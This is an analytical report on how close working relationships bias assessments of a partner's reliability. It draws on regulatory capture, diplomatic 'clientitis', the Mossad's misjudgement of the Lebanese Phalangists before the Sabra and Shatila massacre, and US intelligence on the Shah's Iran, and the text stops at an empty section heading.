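# How close working relationships bias assessments of a partner's reliability

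## What the problem is and how closeness can change a judgement

An assessor is a person or body that estimates how reliable, competent or well-intentioned another party is. Many assessors also work with the party they assess, which this report calls their partner. For example, intelligence officers judge a militia they have supplied for years, accountants audit a company whose finance director they have known for a decade, and bank examiners report on a bank where they have their desks. When someone asks the assessor whether to rely on the partner, years of shared work may make the answer better informed than any outsider's, but they can also make it too kind without the assessor noticing.

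Closeness here means sustained contact and cooperation between assessor and partner. One can measure it by how long it has lasted, how often the two meet, and whether they share a workplace or a task. Familiarity bias is the part of the assessor's error that comes from closeness and favours the partner. If an auditor would have overrated a company on the first morning, that error is not familiarity bias, because closeness did not cause it.

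The question "can we rely on them?" also combines questions about competence, intention and reliability. Competence is what a partner is able to do, intention is what it wants to do, and reliability is whether it repeatedly does what it has undertaken to do, even when that requires sacrifice. A builder may be skilled and honest but turn up only three days a week. An adviser may correctly count an army's rifles and judge its generals' loyalties, but still be wrong about whether its soldiers will stand and fight.

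Partners tend not to get a detached assessment. In *Know Thy Partner*, the defence journalist Oren (2021) points out that armies have staff officers who track their own forces and others who study the enemy, but partners don't fit clearly into either job. In *The Unique Challenge of Assessing Partners and Allies*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, Itai Shapira adds that most of what a state knows about a partner comes from direct contact rather than espionage. The people who hold this information are therefore mostly those close to the partner.

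### Five routes from closeness to a favourable error

Closeness most obviously changes a judgement through liking and trust. People who work side by side often grow fond of each other, and fondness makes bad news harder to believe. For example, a landlord who has had coffee with a tenant every month for six years may forget, when the next landlord calls for a reference, that the rent came late for two winters. Very little contact can be enough to start this. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, the legal scholar Kwak (2014) quotes the blogger Steve Randy Waldman on a meeting with US Treasury officials in 2009. Kwak notes that the only material benefit on offer was cookies, but Waldman concluded "I have been corrupted, a little" because he left with more sympathy for the officials than he had when he arrived.

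Even without feeling any warmth towards a partner, an assessor can also go wrong by generalising from ordinary dealings. Daily cooperation shows how a partner behaves in normal conditions, but the assessor usually needs to know how the partner would behave in a rare event, such as a war or a bank run. Suppose a family has a babysitter who is always punctual and whom the children adore. The parents can't learn from this what she would do if the kitchen caught fire, but they have no other evidence, so they use it. Oren gives the example of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, whose officers vouched for Lebanese militia leaders after many friendly meetings that had revealed little about how the militia would fight.

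Dependence on access is the assessor's need for information or entry that the partner can withhold. For example, a mother knows what her teenage son does at weekends only because he tells her. If she reacts sharply, he will stop telling her, so she reacts mildly and asks fewer awkward questions. She then hears fewer awkward answers, and her opinion of his weekends improves. Intelligence services have the same difficulty with liaison, their standing working contact with a foreign service, movement or militia. *Foreign Intelligence Liaison* (Sims, 2006) advised the US government to balance its dependence on such contacts by developing its own sources. A service with its own sources has less to lose when it doubts a partner's word.

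The assessor may also have a stake in the partner's success, because the assessor's own work or reputation looks better if the partner turns out well. A manager who hired someone over a colleague's objections has every reason to see promise when the director asks six months later how the new employee is doing. Oren writes that liaison officers are keen to state, or overstate, the value of the contacts they have built. He also thinks it runs against human nature and professional pride for military trainers to admit that their life's work was worthless. Shapira names the "sunk cost" fallacy, the reluctance to write off what one has already put in, as one source of overestimates. A stake can also distort the judgement of people who have hardly met the partner, such as a minister who has built a policy on the partner, so some of this error comes from commitment to the policy rather than from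 closeness.

The last route is identification, in which the assessor comes to see itself as one of the partner's group and adopts the partner's view of what is normal. For example, a lodger who has lived for three years in a chaotic house sincerely tells a visitor that the kitchen is clean. Kwak tells an anecdote from 2010, when a team preparing the new US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau visited a large financial institution. An executive there introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. The person replied, "No, I'm one of you," but worked for the institution's regulator, which would typically have kept staff on the premises.

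Experiments support the idea that belonging to a group affects trust, but they do not prove that it causes error. Kwak cites a study of a Swiss officer training programme that assigned trainees to platoons at random. Trainees trusted members of their own platoon more than members of others, and because the assignment was random, prior friendship cannot explain the difference. But familiarity bias is only the trust that goes beyond what a partner's conduct justifies. At least some of the extra trust in this study was accurate, because trainees also behaved in a more trustworthy way towards their own platoon.

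### Sincere error, bribery, deception and ignorance

A report may flatter a partner for reasons unrelated to these routes. A bribed assessor writes an opinion he doesn't hold because somebody pays him to, whereas an assessor with familiarity bias usually believes what he writes. Deception changes the evidence itself, so a company's forged accounts would also mislead a complete stranger. Someone who simply lacks information about a partner can guess too low as easily as too high.

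In practice these causes combine. An assessor who likes a partner checks less, which makes it easier for a dishonest partner to deceive him. One form of dependence on access is close to bribery. An official knows that a firm is in trouble but writes a mild report so that the firm will keep talking to him, so closeness distorts what he reports without changing his private estimate.

The right remedy depends on the cause. Prosecutors can punish bribery, and rules on gifts and later employment can make it rarer, but neither affects an assessor who has taken nothing and believes what she writes. Kwak makes the same point about financial regulation, where laws that guard only against material self-interest protect the process from bribery but not from other kinds of influence. Better detection of forgeries helps against deception, and more information corrects ignorance. But assessors usually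 learn more about a partner by spending more time with it, which may make their estimate worse if the problem is familiarity bias.

### Localitis, clientitis and regulatory capture

Government officials gave the problem mock-medical names. Time's *Consternation Piece*, an article from the Second World War, reports cases of what Washington called "local-itis". The main case was General Douglas MacArthur, who was campaigning through the press with Australian politicians for a change in American strategy that would favour his own theatre of war. Diplomats came to use "localitis", and also "clientitis" or "clientism", for embassy staff who grow so sympathetic to the host country that they defend its government as if they worked for it. Sweeney (2006), in *Nothing but the Truth*, treats clientism as a question about lying. He writes that a diplomat must sometimes lie for his country, and asks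 whether he will lie only to the government to which he is accredited. Sweeney also remarks that even very truthful people alter what they perceive to suit their assumptions. This would make a diplomat's reports home misleading even if he did not lie.

Scholars of regulation have a related idea called regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of those it regulates, through reward, dependence or shared outlook. The usual reference is the economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), which argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Stigler described a trade in which an industry gives the governing party votes and resources, and in return the state can hand out subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products and fix prices. As one sign of this, he noted that the US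 Civil Aeronautics Board had not let a single new trunk airline start since the board was created in 1938.

Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, and that political scientists and historians such as Samuel Huntington and Marver Bernstein had described captured agencies in the 1950s. Stigler added an economic explanation, which led him to conclude that it was useless to preach to commissioners who favoured the railways. Getting a different commission would require changing its political support and rewarding the commissioners on some basis unrelated to their services to the industry.

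Closeness plays no part in Stigler's account, because his politicians and regulators respond to incentives and would do so even if they had never met anyone from the industry. Kwak's idea of "cultural capture" includes closeness. In *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013), a short notice of his research, Kwak says that one can observe the same outcomes as in traditional capture without any actual corruption. His chapter names three mechanisms. Regulators more readily adopt the positions of people they see as members of their own group, people they see as having higher status, and people in their social networks. The first and last correspond roughly to identification and liking. Status can have this effect without closeness, since a regulator may defer to a famous banker he has never met.

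Regulatory capture therefore only partly overlaps with familiarity bias. It covers rules and court interventions as well as estimates of whether a firm is sound, and it includes plain reward. But it applies only to regulators, whereas a liaison officer or an auditor can overrate a partner too. Regular contact also doesn't always lead to capture. Kwak gives the example of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which scholars often describe as not captured by the industries it regulates, perhaps because people who seek work there already think of themselves as protectors of the environment. Closeness can also begin long before someone becomes an inspector. An employee of the federal agency that oversaw offshore drilling told investigators that almost all its inspectors had worked for oil companies on the same platforms and had grown up in the same towns as the crews. Replacing inspectors every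 few years would do little about that if the agency kept recruiting from those towns.

### What the close assessor knows

A distant assessor is not necessarily the better judge, since a good opinion of a partner after ten years may reflect ten years of good conduct. Shapira holds that diplomats and policy staff have "unique and crucial relevant knowledge" of partners, and that intelligence agencies therefore cannot assess partners alone. He expects disagreement between those who want the agencies to contribute their methods to a joint estimate and those who say that direct contact rules out a neutral standpoint, and that the agencies should leave the task to policy staff, who should approach it with great modesty. As he describes them, neither side identifies an assessor with both close knowledge of the partner and distance from it.

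Financial regulators have the same problem. *Corrupt or Collaborative*, a report from the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, observes that firms know more than the officials who supervise them. Officials need a great deal of contact with firms to do their work, and it is hard to say objectively whether a given relationship is essential or corrupting.

Efforts to limit closeness can also do harm. As US secretary of state, Henry Kissinger tried to stamp out localitis, also called clientitis, and set out to change a system in which diplomats could spend years in one country. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Kissinger’s legacy in the Foreign Service* accepts that clientitis was a real problem but argues that his legacy was to devalue expertise. Anthony Lake, a diplomat and later national security adviser, argued that if people make the accusation by reflex, officers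 in the field may stop sending home accurate analysis that sounds sympathetic.

Assessors can underestimate partners as well as overestimate them. In 2022, senior American officials conceded that they might have underestimated how strongly Ukraine, a partner, would resist the Russian invasion. An assessor who knows a lot about a partner but is modestly biased in its favour can be more accurate than an unbiased one who is mostly guessing.

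### What would count as evidence

Assessors with familiarity bias sincerely believe their own judgements, so asking them cannot reveal the bias, and a favourable decision does not prove it. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, examines the US Securities and Exchange Commission's investigation of Goldman Sachs over a mortgage security. The head of the commission's team on such securities had described defendants in an email as "good people who have done one bad thing". James Kidney, a staff lawyer who wanted to pursue senior executives, warned his colleagues against adopting the thinking of the people who sponsored these products. Kwak calls the email a smoking gun, but grants that the commission might have lost the broader case Kidney wanted to bring, and that regulatory decisions always have more than one sufficient cause. The email is therefore good evidence that the team's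 head sympathised with defendants, but weaker evidence that his sympathy changed the decision.

Stigler's statistics had a similar weakness. He found that American states in the early 1930s set looser weight limits for trucks where railway hauls were longer, and he inferred that railways used the limits to hold back trucks on the short routes where the two competed. Carrigan and Coglianese relay a rival explanation, that thinly populated states would have longer hauls and fewer people for heavy trucks to endanger. A legislature that cared only about the public might therefore have set the same limits.

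One way around this problem is to check the judgement against an independent measure of the truth. For example, the partner fights or runs away, the borrower repays or defaults, or a second inspector measures the same chimney without knowing the first result. A single outcome is weak evidence, however. Kwak compares it to a football team that takes a sensible gamble and fails, which does not show that the decision was bad. A series of judgements would show familiarity bias if they erred in the partner's favour, and erred further as closeness grew.

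The other way is to find two assessors who judge the same partner at the same time but differ in closeness. Oren's cases have this form. The head of Israeli military intelligence disputed the Mossad's rosy view of its Lebanese partners, and an outside inspectorate kept criticising an Afghan effort that American trainers had spent years building. The partner's actual quality cannot explain the gap between two such judgements, but a difference in knowledge can, since the closer assessor may be kinder because she has seen more. Only an outcome or an independent measurement can show which assessor was nearer the truth.

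How an assessor came to work closely with a partner also matters. People seek out partners they already think well of and drop the ones who disappoint them, so long relationships would be associated with high opinions even if closeness had no effect. This is much less of a problem when an agency assigns its inspectors at random or rotates them on a fixed schedule, because the inspectors' earlier opinions then don't affect who works with whom.

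## The Mossad and the Lebanese Phalangists, 1975 to 1982

Between 1975 and 1982, the Mossad dealt with the leaders of the Phalangists, a Lebanese militia, and thought Israel could rely on them. Military Intelligence, the Israeli army's intelligence branch, had less contact with them and disagreed. In September 1982 the army let the militia into Sabra and Shatila, two Palestinian refugee camps in Beirut, where militiamen murdered hundreds of people.

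An Israeli commission of inquiry then questioned both agencies. Yitzhak Kahan, president of Israel's Supreme Court, chaired it, with a second Supreme Court judge and a reserve general as the other members. It heard 58 witnesses. Its report is the main source on the disagreement, and the public part appears in Jewish Virtual Library's *First Lebanon War* (1983).

### The militia and its supplier

The Phalangists were the strongest armed force among Lebanon's Maronite Christians. Pierre Gemayel founded the organisation, and his son Bashir led it. In June 1982 it had about 2,000 full-time soldiers, and about 5,000 when fully mobilised. In the civil war that began in 1975, it fought Palestinian armed groups and their Lebanese allies, and both sides massacred civilians. Palestinian fighters slaughtered many residents of the Christian town of Damour in January 1976. That August, Christian forces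 captured the Tel Zaatar refugee camp, and by the commission's account thousands of Palestinian refugees died in the massacre there.

Israel's contacts with Lebanese Christian leaders began before the war. Haaretz's *What Historical Mossad Files Reveal About 'Israel's Most Planned War'* (2022) describes a Mossad document that dates them to 1958, when President Camille Chamoun asked for help because he feared losing power. Chamoun asked again in 1975, and this time Israel sent arms by sea, including 6,000 rifles and 140 mortars. The document's unnamed author admits that there was "no profound discussion" with the Christians about where this would lead. The early contacts were sociable. One Israeli visitor recalled a meal with Bashir at his parents' home, though Bashir's brother Amine, who came in from the front in uniform, would barely shake hands.

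Israel also trained the Phalangists and promised to come to their aid if their existence was in danger. According to a document that the commission called exhibit 189, the Mossad ran the contacts and Military Intelligence took a smaller part in them, but both agencies had to write evaluations of the Phalangists and send them to everyone concerned. The Mossad was therefore managing the relationship while advising the government on whether it was a good idea.

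### Two judgements of one partner

According to the commission, the Mossad generally considered the Phalangists trustworthy and favored closer Israeli cooperation with them, though it did not ignore their faults. Military Intelligence stressed the danger of the relationship, mainly because it considered the Phalangists unreliable and militarily weak. The commission attributed the Mossad's attitude largely to its "constant and close contact with the Phalangist elite".

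The head of the Mossad, Nahum Admoni, more or less agreed. He testified that the agency had tried to be objective, but that he had to accept that subjective relations had also developed, because "when you talk to people, relationships are formed". His testimony deserves some weight, since the head of an agency doesn't normally gain by admitting that his officers had become partial. But he offered it as an assumption and did not cite any report that closeness had distorted. After a massacre, it was also less damaging to admit partiality than to admit that the Mossad had seen the danger and kept quiet.

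Journalists have described the contact in more detail. Oren writes that Gemayel and his lieutenants trained on Israeli ranges, where they had long philosophical talks with their mentors and impressed them as urbane and determined. Hecht (1983), translated in *From the Israeli Press*, describes Mossad officers eating with the Phalangists, staying up all night at their parties and gambling with them at the casino in Jounieh. Hecht, a radio reporter, admits that the French manners, the quotations from philosophers and the secretaries' perfume at the Phalangists' headquarters made him forget for a while that his hosts were murderers. He also reports that Gemayel spoke less agreeably about Israel after winning the Lebanese presidency in August 1982, and that Mossad officers made excuses for him. Much of this comes from unnamed people close to the intelligence agencies, at least one of them in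 Military Intelligence, who had reason to make their rivals look foolish.

One exchange of documents is better evidence, because it involves an assessor who was close to the Phalangists and judged them unfavorably. At the beginning of the 1982 war, a Military Intelligence officer whom the commission called intelligence officer A was a liaison officer in the Mossad's mission at Phalangist headquarters. He wrote an assessment (exhibit 171) that judged the Phalangists' conduct in the war and their aims for the future to be bad for Israel. The Mossad vigorously rejected it (exhibit 172).

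Officer A met the same people in the same building as the Mossad's officers, so his negative view is hard to attribute to knowing the Phalangists only through documents. But he answered to another organisation, and his superiors had not built the relationship and would not lose face if it failed. Contact with the Phalangists evidently did not make everyone think well of them, and it may have done so only when combined with a stake in their success. However, he is only one officer, he had probably spent less time with the Phalangists than the Mossad's veterans had, and he may have arrived with his own agency's low opinion of them.

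Major General Amir Drori, who commanded Israeli forces in the north, is a second example. The commission wrote that he knew, mainly from his constant contact with the Phalangists, that they might act in an uncontrolled way. Hecht says that Drori avoided meeting them socially and kept his dealings with them to the necessary minimum, so his contact with them, though also frequent, was for work.

### Why the Mossad thought the massacres were over

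The Mossad had information about the Phalangists' record. The commission found that when heads of the agency met Bashir Gemayel, his remarks left no doubt that he meant to eliminate "the Palestinian problem in Lebanon" once he had power, if necessary by aberrant methods. There were also reports that Phalangists had massacred women and children in villages of the Druze, a religious minority in Lebanon, and that the militia's intelligence unit, under Elie Hobeika, had killed Palestinians.

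Excerpts published later from the commission's secret appendix are more explicit. In The New York Review of Books in 2018, the historian Seth Anziska released translated excerpts that lawyers had obtained for a libel case. In one record, Gemayel says that "several 'Dir Yassins'" might be necessary, a reference to a 1948 massacre of Palestinian villagers. Admoni answered that the Christians would have to refrain from such things as long as the Israeli army was around. Admoni later told the commission that Gemayel always spoke of changing Lebanon's population in terms of killing. According to an excerpt in the newspaper Dawn, Admoni's predecessor, Yitzhak Hofi, testified that when Phalangists spoke of solving the Palestinian problem, they made a hand gesture that meant physical elimination.

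The Mossad officers who knew the Phalangist leaders nevertheless believed when the war began that the massacres were over. They based this partly on their personal impression of the leaders' character and partly on the leaders' interests. They reasoned that Gemayel had strong reason to avoid atrocities, because he wanted to govern a country in which at least half the people were Muslims and would need relations with the Arab world. This was plausible, since politicians sometimes become more careful as they get closer to office. But the argument covered only Gemayel's own incentives. It didn't address whether his men would show the same restraint, or what would happen if he were no longer there to give orders.

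The Phalangists had also behaved well in joint operations. When they helped the Israeli army identify Palestinian fighters in the suburbs of Beirut, they generally did not take revenge on civilians. The commission thought this proved very little, because the Israelis had supervised them closely. They behaved worse when supervision was looser. Israel's chief of staff, Lieutenant General Rafael Eitan, let about 300 Phalangists set up a base in a Druze area on condition that they showed restraint. They did so until Druze committed some murders. Phalangists then took revenge, and the army had to send a small force to keep the two sides apart.

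People can easily count good behaviour of this kind too many times. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reliable partner behaves well in 95% of meetings and an unreliable one in 85%, and that an officer starts with even odds on which of the two he is dealing with. If he treats 30 good meetings as independent evidence, each one multiplies the odds that the partner is reliable by 0.95/0.85, or about 1.118. After all 30, the odds are about 28 to 1, and his confidence that the partner is reliable has risen from 50% to about 97%.

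But if the partner behaved well at all 30 meetings only because it wanted to please the people who supplied its weapons, the officer would learn nothing new from the 29 meetings after the first. The odds would be only 1.118 to 1, and he should be about 53% confident. Real meetings would usually fall between these extremes. But an officer who has sat through all 30 remembers 30 separate occasions on which things went well, so 97% seems cautious to him.

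A bad meeting should count for much more than a good one. In the same illustration, an unreliable partner behaves badly in 15% of meetings and a reliable one in 5%, so one bad meeting divides the odds that the partner is reliable by three and cancels about ten good meetings. An officer who makes excuses for the bad meeting disregards his most informative evidence.

Hecht describes something similar in the two agencies. On 7 July 1980 Bashir Gemayel's men attacked the militia of the Chamoun family, their fellow Christians and allies, and killed parents and children at a country club in Beirut. According to Hecht, opinions within Military Intelligence may have varied before that day, but afterwards the agency firmly opposed close ties. The Mossad still expected a friendly Lebanon under Gemayel and a peace treaty. If this is right, both agencies received the same bad news and only the less involved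 one changed its advice. However, the commission's report doesn't mention the date, and Hecht's account probably depends on people who were proud of changing their minds.

### Sabra and Shatila

Israel invaded Lebanon in June 1982 to fight the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO). Oren writes that an entire war plan, named "Spark", depended on Gemayel and his associates. The Israeli army would do the heavy fighting for about a week, the Phalangists would join it and liberate Beirut, and Gemayel would become president and presumably sign a peace treaty. The Phalangists did little fighting, which Oren treats as proof that the sceptics were right. But according to the commission's report, Eitan had ordered them at the start of the war to stay out of the fighting, because he feared having to rescue them. In mid-June the Israeli cabinet decided that the Phalangists should take West Beirut,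 and they still did no real fighting for it. Their conduct after that decision is fairer evidence of their value as allies. Oren writes that after Gemayel was elected president, he told Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, that circumstances had changed and that he would not sign the treaty.

On 14 September a bomb killed Gemayel. The Israeli army entered West Beirut that night and the next morning, officially to prevent bloodshed. Ariel Sharon, the defence minister, decided with Eitan's agreement to send Phalangists into the refugee camps to look for Palestinian fighters who had stayed behind when the PLO withdrew. This would spare Israeli soldiers and satisfy an Israeli public angry with the Phalangists for leaving the war to others. The commission also accepted that the Phalangists were better than the Israelis at identifying fighters. It found no plot and no Israeli intention to harm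 civilians.

The Phalangists entered Shatila at about six in the evening on 16 September. They came from Hobeika's intelligence unit, and Israeli forces fired flares to light their way. About an hour later, an Israeli lieutenant on the roof of a nearby command post overheard a Phalangist officer ask Hobeika by radio what to do with 50 women and children. Hobeika replied that the officer knew exactly what to do and should never ask such a question again. The lieutenant reported this to the divisional commander, Brigadier General Amos Yaron, who spoke to Hobeika. At about eight, the Phalangists' liaison officer told Israeli officers that his side had killed 300 people, including civilians, and soon afterwards reduced the number to 120. When an intelligence officer raised the fate of the women and children at a briefing that evening, Yaron interrupted him and said that no harm would come to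 them.

Drori ordered the Phalangists to halt late on Friday morning, although he had not heard the figure of 300. Eitan flew to Beirut and met the Phalangist commanders, but he did not ask them about killings. He expressed satisfaction with their operation and let them stay until Saturday morning. The commission's strongest impression from his testimony was that he had been afraid of offending their honour. He had also assumed that they would tell him of any atrocity without his asking. The Mossad had a liaison officer at the Phalangists' headquarters throughout, but he could learn only what they chose to share, and he supplied no information about the killing. The commission considered it unrealistic to have expected any, since the Phalangists knew that Israel would object and had every reason to hide the killing from him.

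The Phalangists left at about eight on Saturday morning. Israeli army intelligence estimated that they had murdered 700 to 800 people, and the commission thought this figure might be closest to the truth. Anziska reports in The New York Review of Books that the historian Bayan Nuwayhed al-Hout later published the verified names of at least 1,390 victims.

### Why the sceptical agency did not prevent it

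A natural remedy for familiarity bias is to have a second agency assess the partner. Israel had such an agency, and its opinion of the Phalangists was low, but someone still had to raise that opinion when the decision about the camps was made, and the decision was hardly discussed. Sharon and Eitan made it in conversations, including one on the roof of the command post. The commission found that nobody held a proper review of the risks during the day and a half before the Phalangists went in. Begin learned of the decision at a cabinet meeting on Thursday evening, after the Phalangists had entered. The deputy prime minister, David Levy, warned at that meeting that he knew what revenge meant to them and "what kind of slaughter" might follow. Nobody responded, and Begin later said that he had been busy drafting the meeting's resolution.

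The director of Military Intelligence, Major General Yehoshua Saguy, testified that he did not know about the plan to send the Phalangists into the camps until Friday morning. The commission did not believe him. He had been on the roof on Wednesday when Sharon and Eitan discussed it, had gone with Sharon to the Phalangists' headquarters, and had sat in Sharon's office on Thursday morning while Sharon spoke of it. The commission reasoned that if he had missed all of this, he must have been wholly indifferent to matters it was his job to follow.

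His agency's written warnings after Gemayel's death were also vague. One paper mentioned Phalangist revenge only to say that some Muslims might welcome the Israeli army as protection from it. Another referred to a general "settling of accounts" in Lebanon. Neither addressed whether Sharon should let the Phalangists into a Palestinian camp without Israeli troops, so a reader could have accepted either paper in full and still sent them in.

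On Friday morning an aide read Saguy a report that the Phalangists had killed about 300 people. Officer A had phoned in the information the night before, stressing that it was important and that Saguy would want to see it. Officer A had said he was convinced there would be a massacre when he heard that the Phalangists were in the camps, before anyone mentioned the 300. But the report reached Saguy without officer A's name, and Saguy's staff thought it came from the operations side of the army and assumed somebody else was handling it. Saguy's head of research knew the source but still doubted the report, because the number seemed too high and nobody had confirmed it. Saguy ordered a check. He met Eitan and Sharon that morning but did not mention the report to either.

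He explained this to the commission by saying that people had labelled him an opponent of the Phalangists for four years, and he asked what he could say now that Sharon had ordered the operation. "I simply step aside in this matter," he testified. The commission thought this also explained his behaviour earlier in the week, when he had withdrawn from the subject because he knew the ministers had accepted the Mossad's view and rejected his. It ruled that the fear of being ignored did not excuse him, found him in breach of his duty, and recommended that he not continue in his post.

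Although Saguy should have spoken up, his fear was reasonable. Oren writes that people dismissed his doubts as jealousy of the Mossad, and that his own deputy bypassed him to win favour with Eitan. A minister, Mordechai Zipori, was dismissed in a similar way that Friday, when he telephoned the foreign minister, Yitzhak Shamir, after hearing from a journalist that there was a slaughter in the camps. Shamir did almost nothing. He told the commission that he had been influenced by knowing that Zipori had always opposed cooperation with the Phalangists. Once colleagues know someone as a critic of a partner, they can attribute each new warning to his attitude, and he may come to feel that warning them is pointless.

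The inquiry treated the Mossad more leniently than Saguy's agency. Admoni had headed the Mossad for only four days when he attended the Thursday cabinet meeting, where he did not comment on the Phalangists' entry into the camps. The commission held that he should have spoken but did not regard his silence as serious. According to cabinet records described in Ynetnews' *Minister in 1983*, Saguy asked how his agency could be to blame when events had confirmed its warnings, while the Mossad, which had run the contacts, suffered no damage. Sharon told the cabinet that both agencies had misjudged the situation.

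Some evidence supports Sharon's version. Most of the Military Intelligence and Mossad experts whose views came before the commission said that nobody could have foreseen a massacre or that it had seemed unlikely. The commission gave these statements no weight, because it thought the experts wanted to justify their own failure to object, and because other officers had warned of exactly this danger. But for years Military Intelligence had complained mainly that the Phalangists were unreliable and weak. It could have been right about that without having worked out what they would do to unarmed people.

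### Whether closeness was the cause

The ministers' wishes are the most serious alternative explanation. Sharon became defence minister in 1981, and Hecht writes that within three months he had found that the Mossad's involvement with the Phalangists suited his plans for Lebanon. A unit in his ministry used the Mossad's information to write papers that supported him, and Military Intelligence had no chance of prevailing in the decisive meetings. On this account, the Mossad's opinion won because Sharon wanted it to, and familiarity bias explains at most why there was a favourable opinion for him to use.

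Anziska goes further in The New York Review of Books. He finds no evidence in the secret appendix that Israeli officials ordered the massacre, but argues that they knew what the Phalangists intended and wanted the alliance anyway. A report that the militia had "terminated" 500 people reached Sharon and Shamir on 23 June. At a meeting with Gemayel on 31 July, Saguy himself said it was time for Gemayel's men to prepare a plan to deal with the Palestinians. If Anziska is right, the ministers' failure was mostly moral, and a more accurate estimate of the Phalangists would have changed little.

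Eitan, however, told the commission that if anyone had warned him of a massacre, the Phalangists "would not have entered the camps". This claim served his interests, and he had told the cabinet on Thursday evening that the Phalangists were thinking only of revenge, so he hardly needed the warning. The commission concluded that Sharon and Eitan should have seen the danger without help from the experts. Israel might therefore have let the Phalangists into the camps even if the Mossad's reports had been free of bias.

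The effect of the Mossad's own preferences is harder to separate from that of its closeness to the Phalangists. Hecht believes that after several failures the agency badly wanted to present Israel with a strategic success. In its papers, it reminded ministers that Hafez al-Assad came from a small minority and governed Syria successfully, and argued that a Maronite could do the same in Lebanon. Sharon was enthusiastic despite having far less shared history with the Phalangists, but the Mossad officers who knew them best also had the most to lose if the project failed. Officer A is the only person in the published record who clearly had daily contact with them without that stake, and he was negative about them. This suggests that the stake mattered at least as much as personal contact.

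Rivalry between the agencies probably made each more stubborn, and it may explain why the Mossad rejected officer A's assessment so vigorously. It doesn't explain why the Mossad leaned in the Phalangists' favour to begin with, but it could have made Military Intelligence too negative about them. Hecht notes that the army had a Lebanese client of its own, Major Saad Haddad's militia in the south, and that the patrons of the two militias competed for money. Military Intelligence was part of that army, and its low opinion of the Phalangists wasn't necessarily neutral just because it turned out to be nearer the truth.

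The commission's report supports only limited conclusions because it examined the days around the massacre and treated the earlier years as background. In a 1983 article for MERIP, the journalist Konrad Ege objected that it had passed over the responsibility of the Mossad, which had armed and trained the Phalangists for seven years. He also wrote that Hobeika, whose unit carried out the killing, had been the Mossad's chief contact in the militia. If so, the Mossad's officers knew him about as well as any outsider could.

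Later archival work has not settled the matter. *Mossad Says Can't Find Archival Papers on 1982 Lebanon Massacre* (Aderet, 2022) reports that a lawyer for the agency told Israel's High Court in April 2022 that it was having difficulty locating its old files on the militias. That September the state released the document that Haaretz reported, a set of approved passages with no date or signature. The document calls the Lebanese an "asset" and says that the army, rather than Begin and his government, told the Mossad what to do with them. Hecht had written almost the opposite, that the Mossad drew the state into Lebanon despite doubts within the army. Each account comes from people with a reason to blame the other side.

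Neither the commission nor Haaretz gives a dated series of the Mossad's assessments from 1975 onwards. Such a series would let a historian check whether the agency's opinion of the Phalangists rose as contact continued, and whether it rose most among the officers who saw them most often. It might also show what the Mossad wrote after the country club killings of 1980. Without it, the case that closeness biased the Mossad depends mainly on Admoni's admission, the commission's reading of the documents, and the different conclusion that officer A reached in the same building. Oren still concludes that people with no vested interest in a partner should review what its handlers say about it, and he thinks the Americans needed this just as badly with the Afghan army.

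## American judgements of the Shah's Iran and the Afghan army

In Lebanon, the Mossad's friendships, contacts and professional pride all pushed it toward the same conclusion, so their effects are hard to tell apart. They are somewhat easier to separate in two American misjudgements. In Iran before the revolution of 1979, American officials needed access that the Shah's government could withhold. In Afghanistan, American advisers graded soldiers they were training themselves, so a bad grade also reflected on the adviser.

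### What the Americans could learn in Iran

Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, the Shah of Iran, owed his throne partly to a coup that the CIA helped bring about in 1953. By the 1970s he was a close American ally, and his country bordered the Soviet Union. Lim writes in *Why The United States Was Caught Off Guard On Iran* that American intelligence took little interest in Iranian politics and concentrated on its sites in northern Iran, which picked up signals from Soviet missile tests. Those sites could operate only with the Shah's permission.

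The Shah also demanded that the Americans stay away from his opponents, apparently because he remembered what the CIA had done in 1953. *Intelligence Reporting on the Iranian Revolution* (Byrne, 2019) reports that Washington gave in to this demand for some time. American diplomats therefore saw the Shah often but had very little contact with his opponents.

Protests against the Shah grew through 1978. In August the CIA judged that Iran was "not in a revolutionary or even 'prerevolutionary' situation". A month later the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency thought the Shah would probably stay actively in power for another ten years. He fled in January 1979, and the exiled cleric Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini took power in February.

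Lim takes both forecasts from a staff study that a subcommittee of the House Intelligence Committee published that January. The subcommittee blamed the administration as well as the agencies. According to UPI's *Pointing the Finger* (1979), it concluded that the administration's attitude towards the Shah was so fixed that it had little interest in news of the opposition. One analyst told the subcommittee, "Until recently, you couldn't give away intelligence on Iran." If this is right, officials missed bad news about their partner partly because nobody had asked for it.

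### Whether SAVAK misled the CIA

Many people blamed the failure on dependence on access. They believed that the Americans avoided the opposition to please the Shah, and learned about it instead from SAVAK, his security service, which had no reason to tell them how many Iranians hated him. Robert Bowie, who ran the CIA's centre for analysis, held a similar view and commissioned a post-mortem from Robert Jervis, a political scientist known for his work on misperception, and John Devlin, a CIA analyst.

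*Analysis of Performance on Iran's Domestic Crisis, mid-1977* (Devlin and Jervis 1979) followed the analysts' work up to early November 1978, when the analysts finally concluded that the Shah might fall. Byrne notes that Jervis later included the report in his book *Why Intelligence Fails*. Looking back, Jervis rejected the story that SAVAK had given the CIA a flattering picture of Iran. He had read the reports on Iran's internal politics and found that almost none came from SAVAK, which collected a lot of information about the protests but did not share it.

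Jervis also doubted that the Shah's wishes had restricted the Americans much. As far as he could tell, neither the CIA nor the State Department had argued for a serious effort to study the opposition, or complained that restrictions prevented one. Almost none of the Americans in Iran spoke good Farsi, so they would have been isolated even if the Shah had encouraged them to mingle. But the lack of complaints is ambiguous. Officials who have accepted for years that a subject is off limits may stop asking about it, and the record would then look the same as if they had never been interested. Bowie had also told Jervis to concentrate more on how well the analysts used their information than on how the embassy and the CIA's station collected it. The post-mortem is therefore weakest on collection, where dependence on access would have done the most damage.

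### What contact with the opposition would have shown

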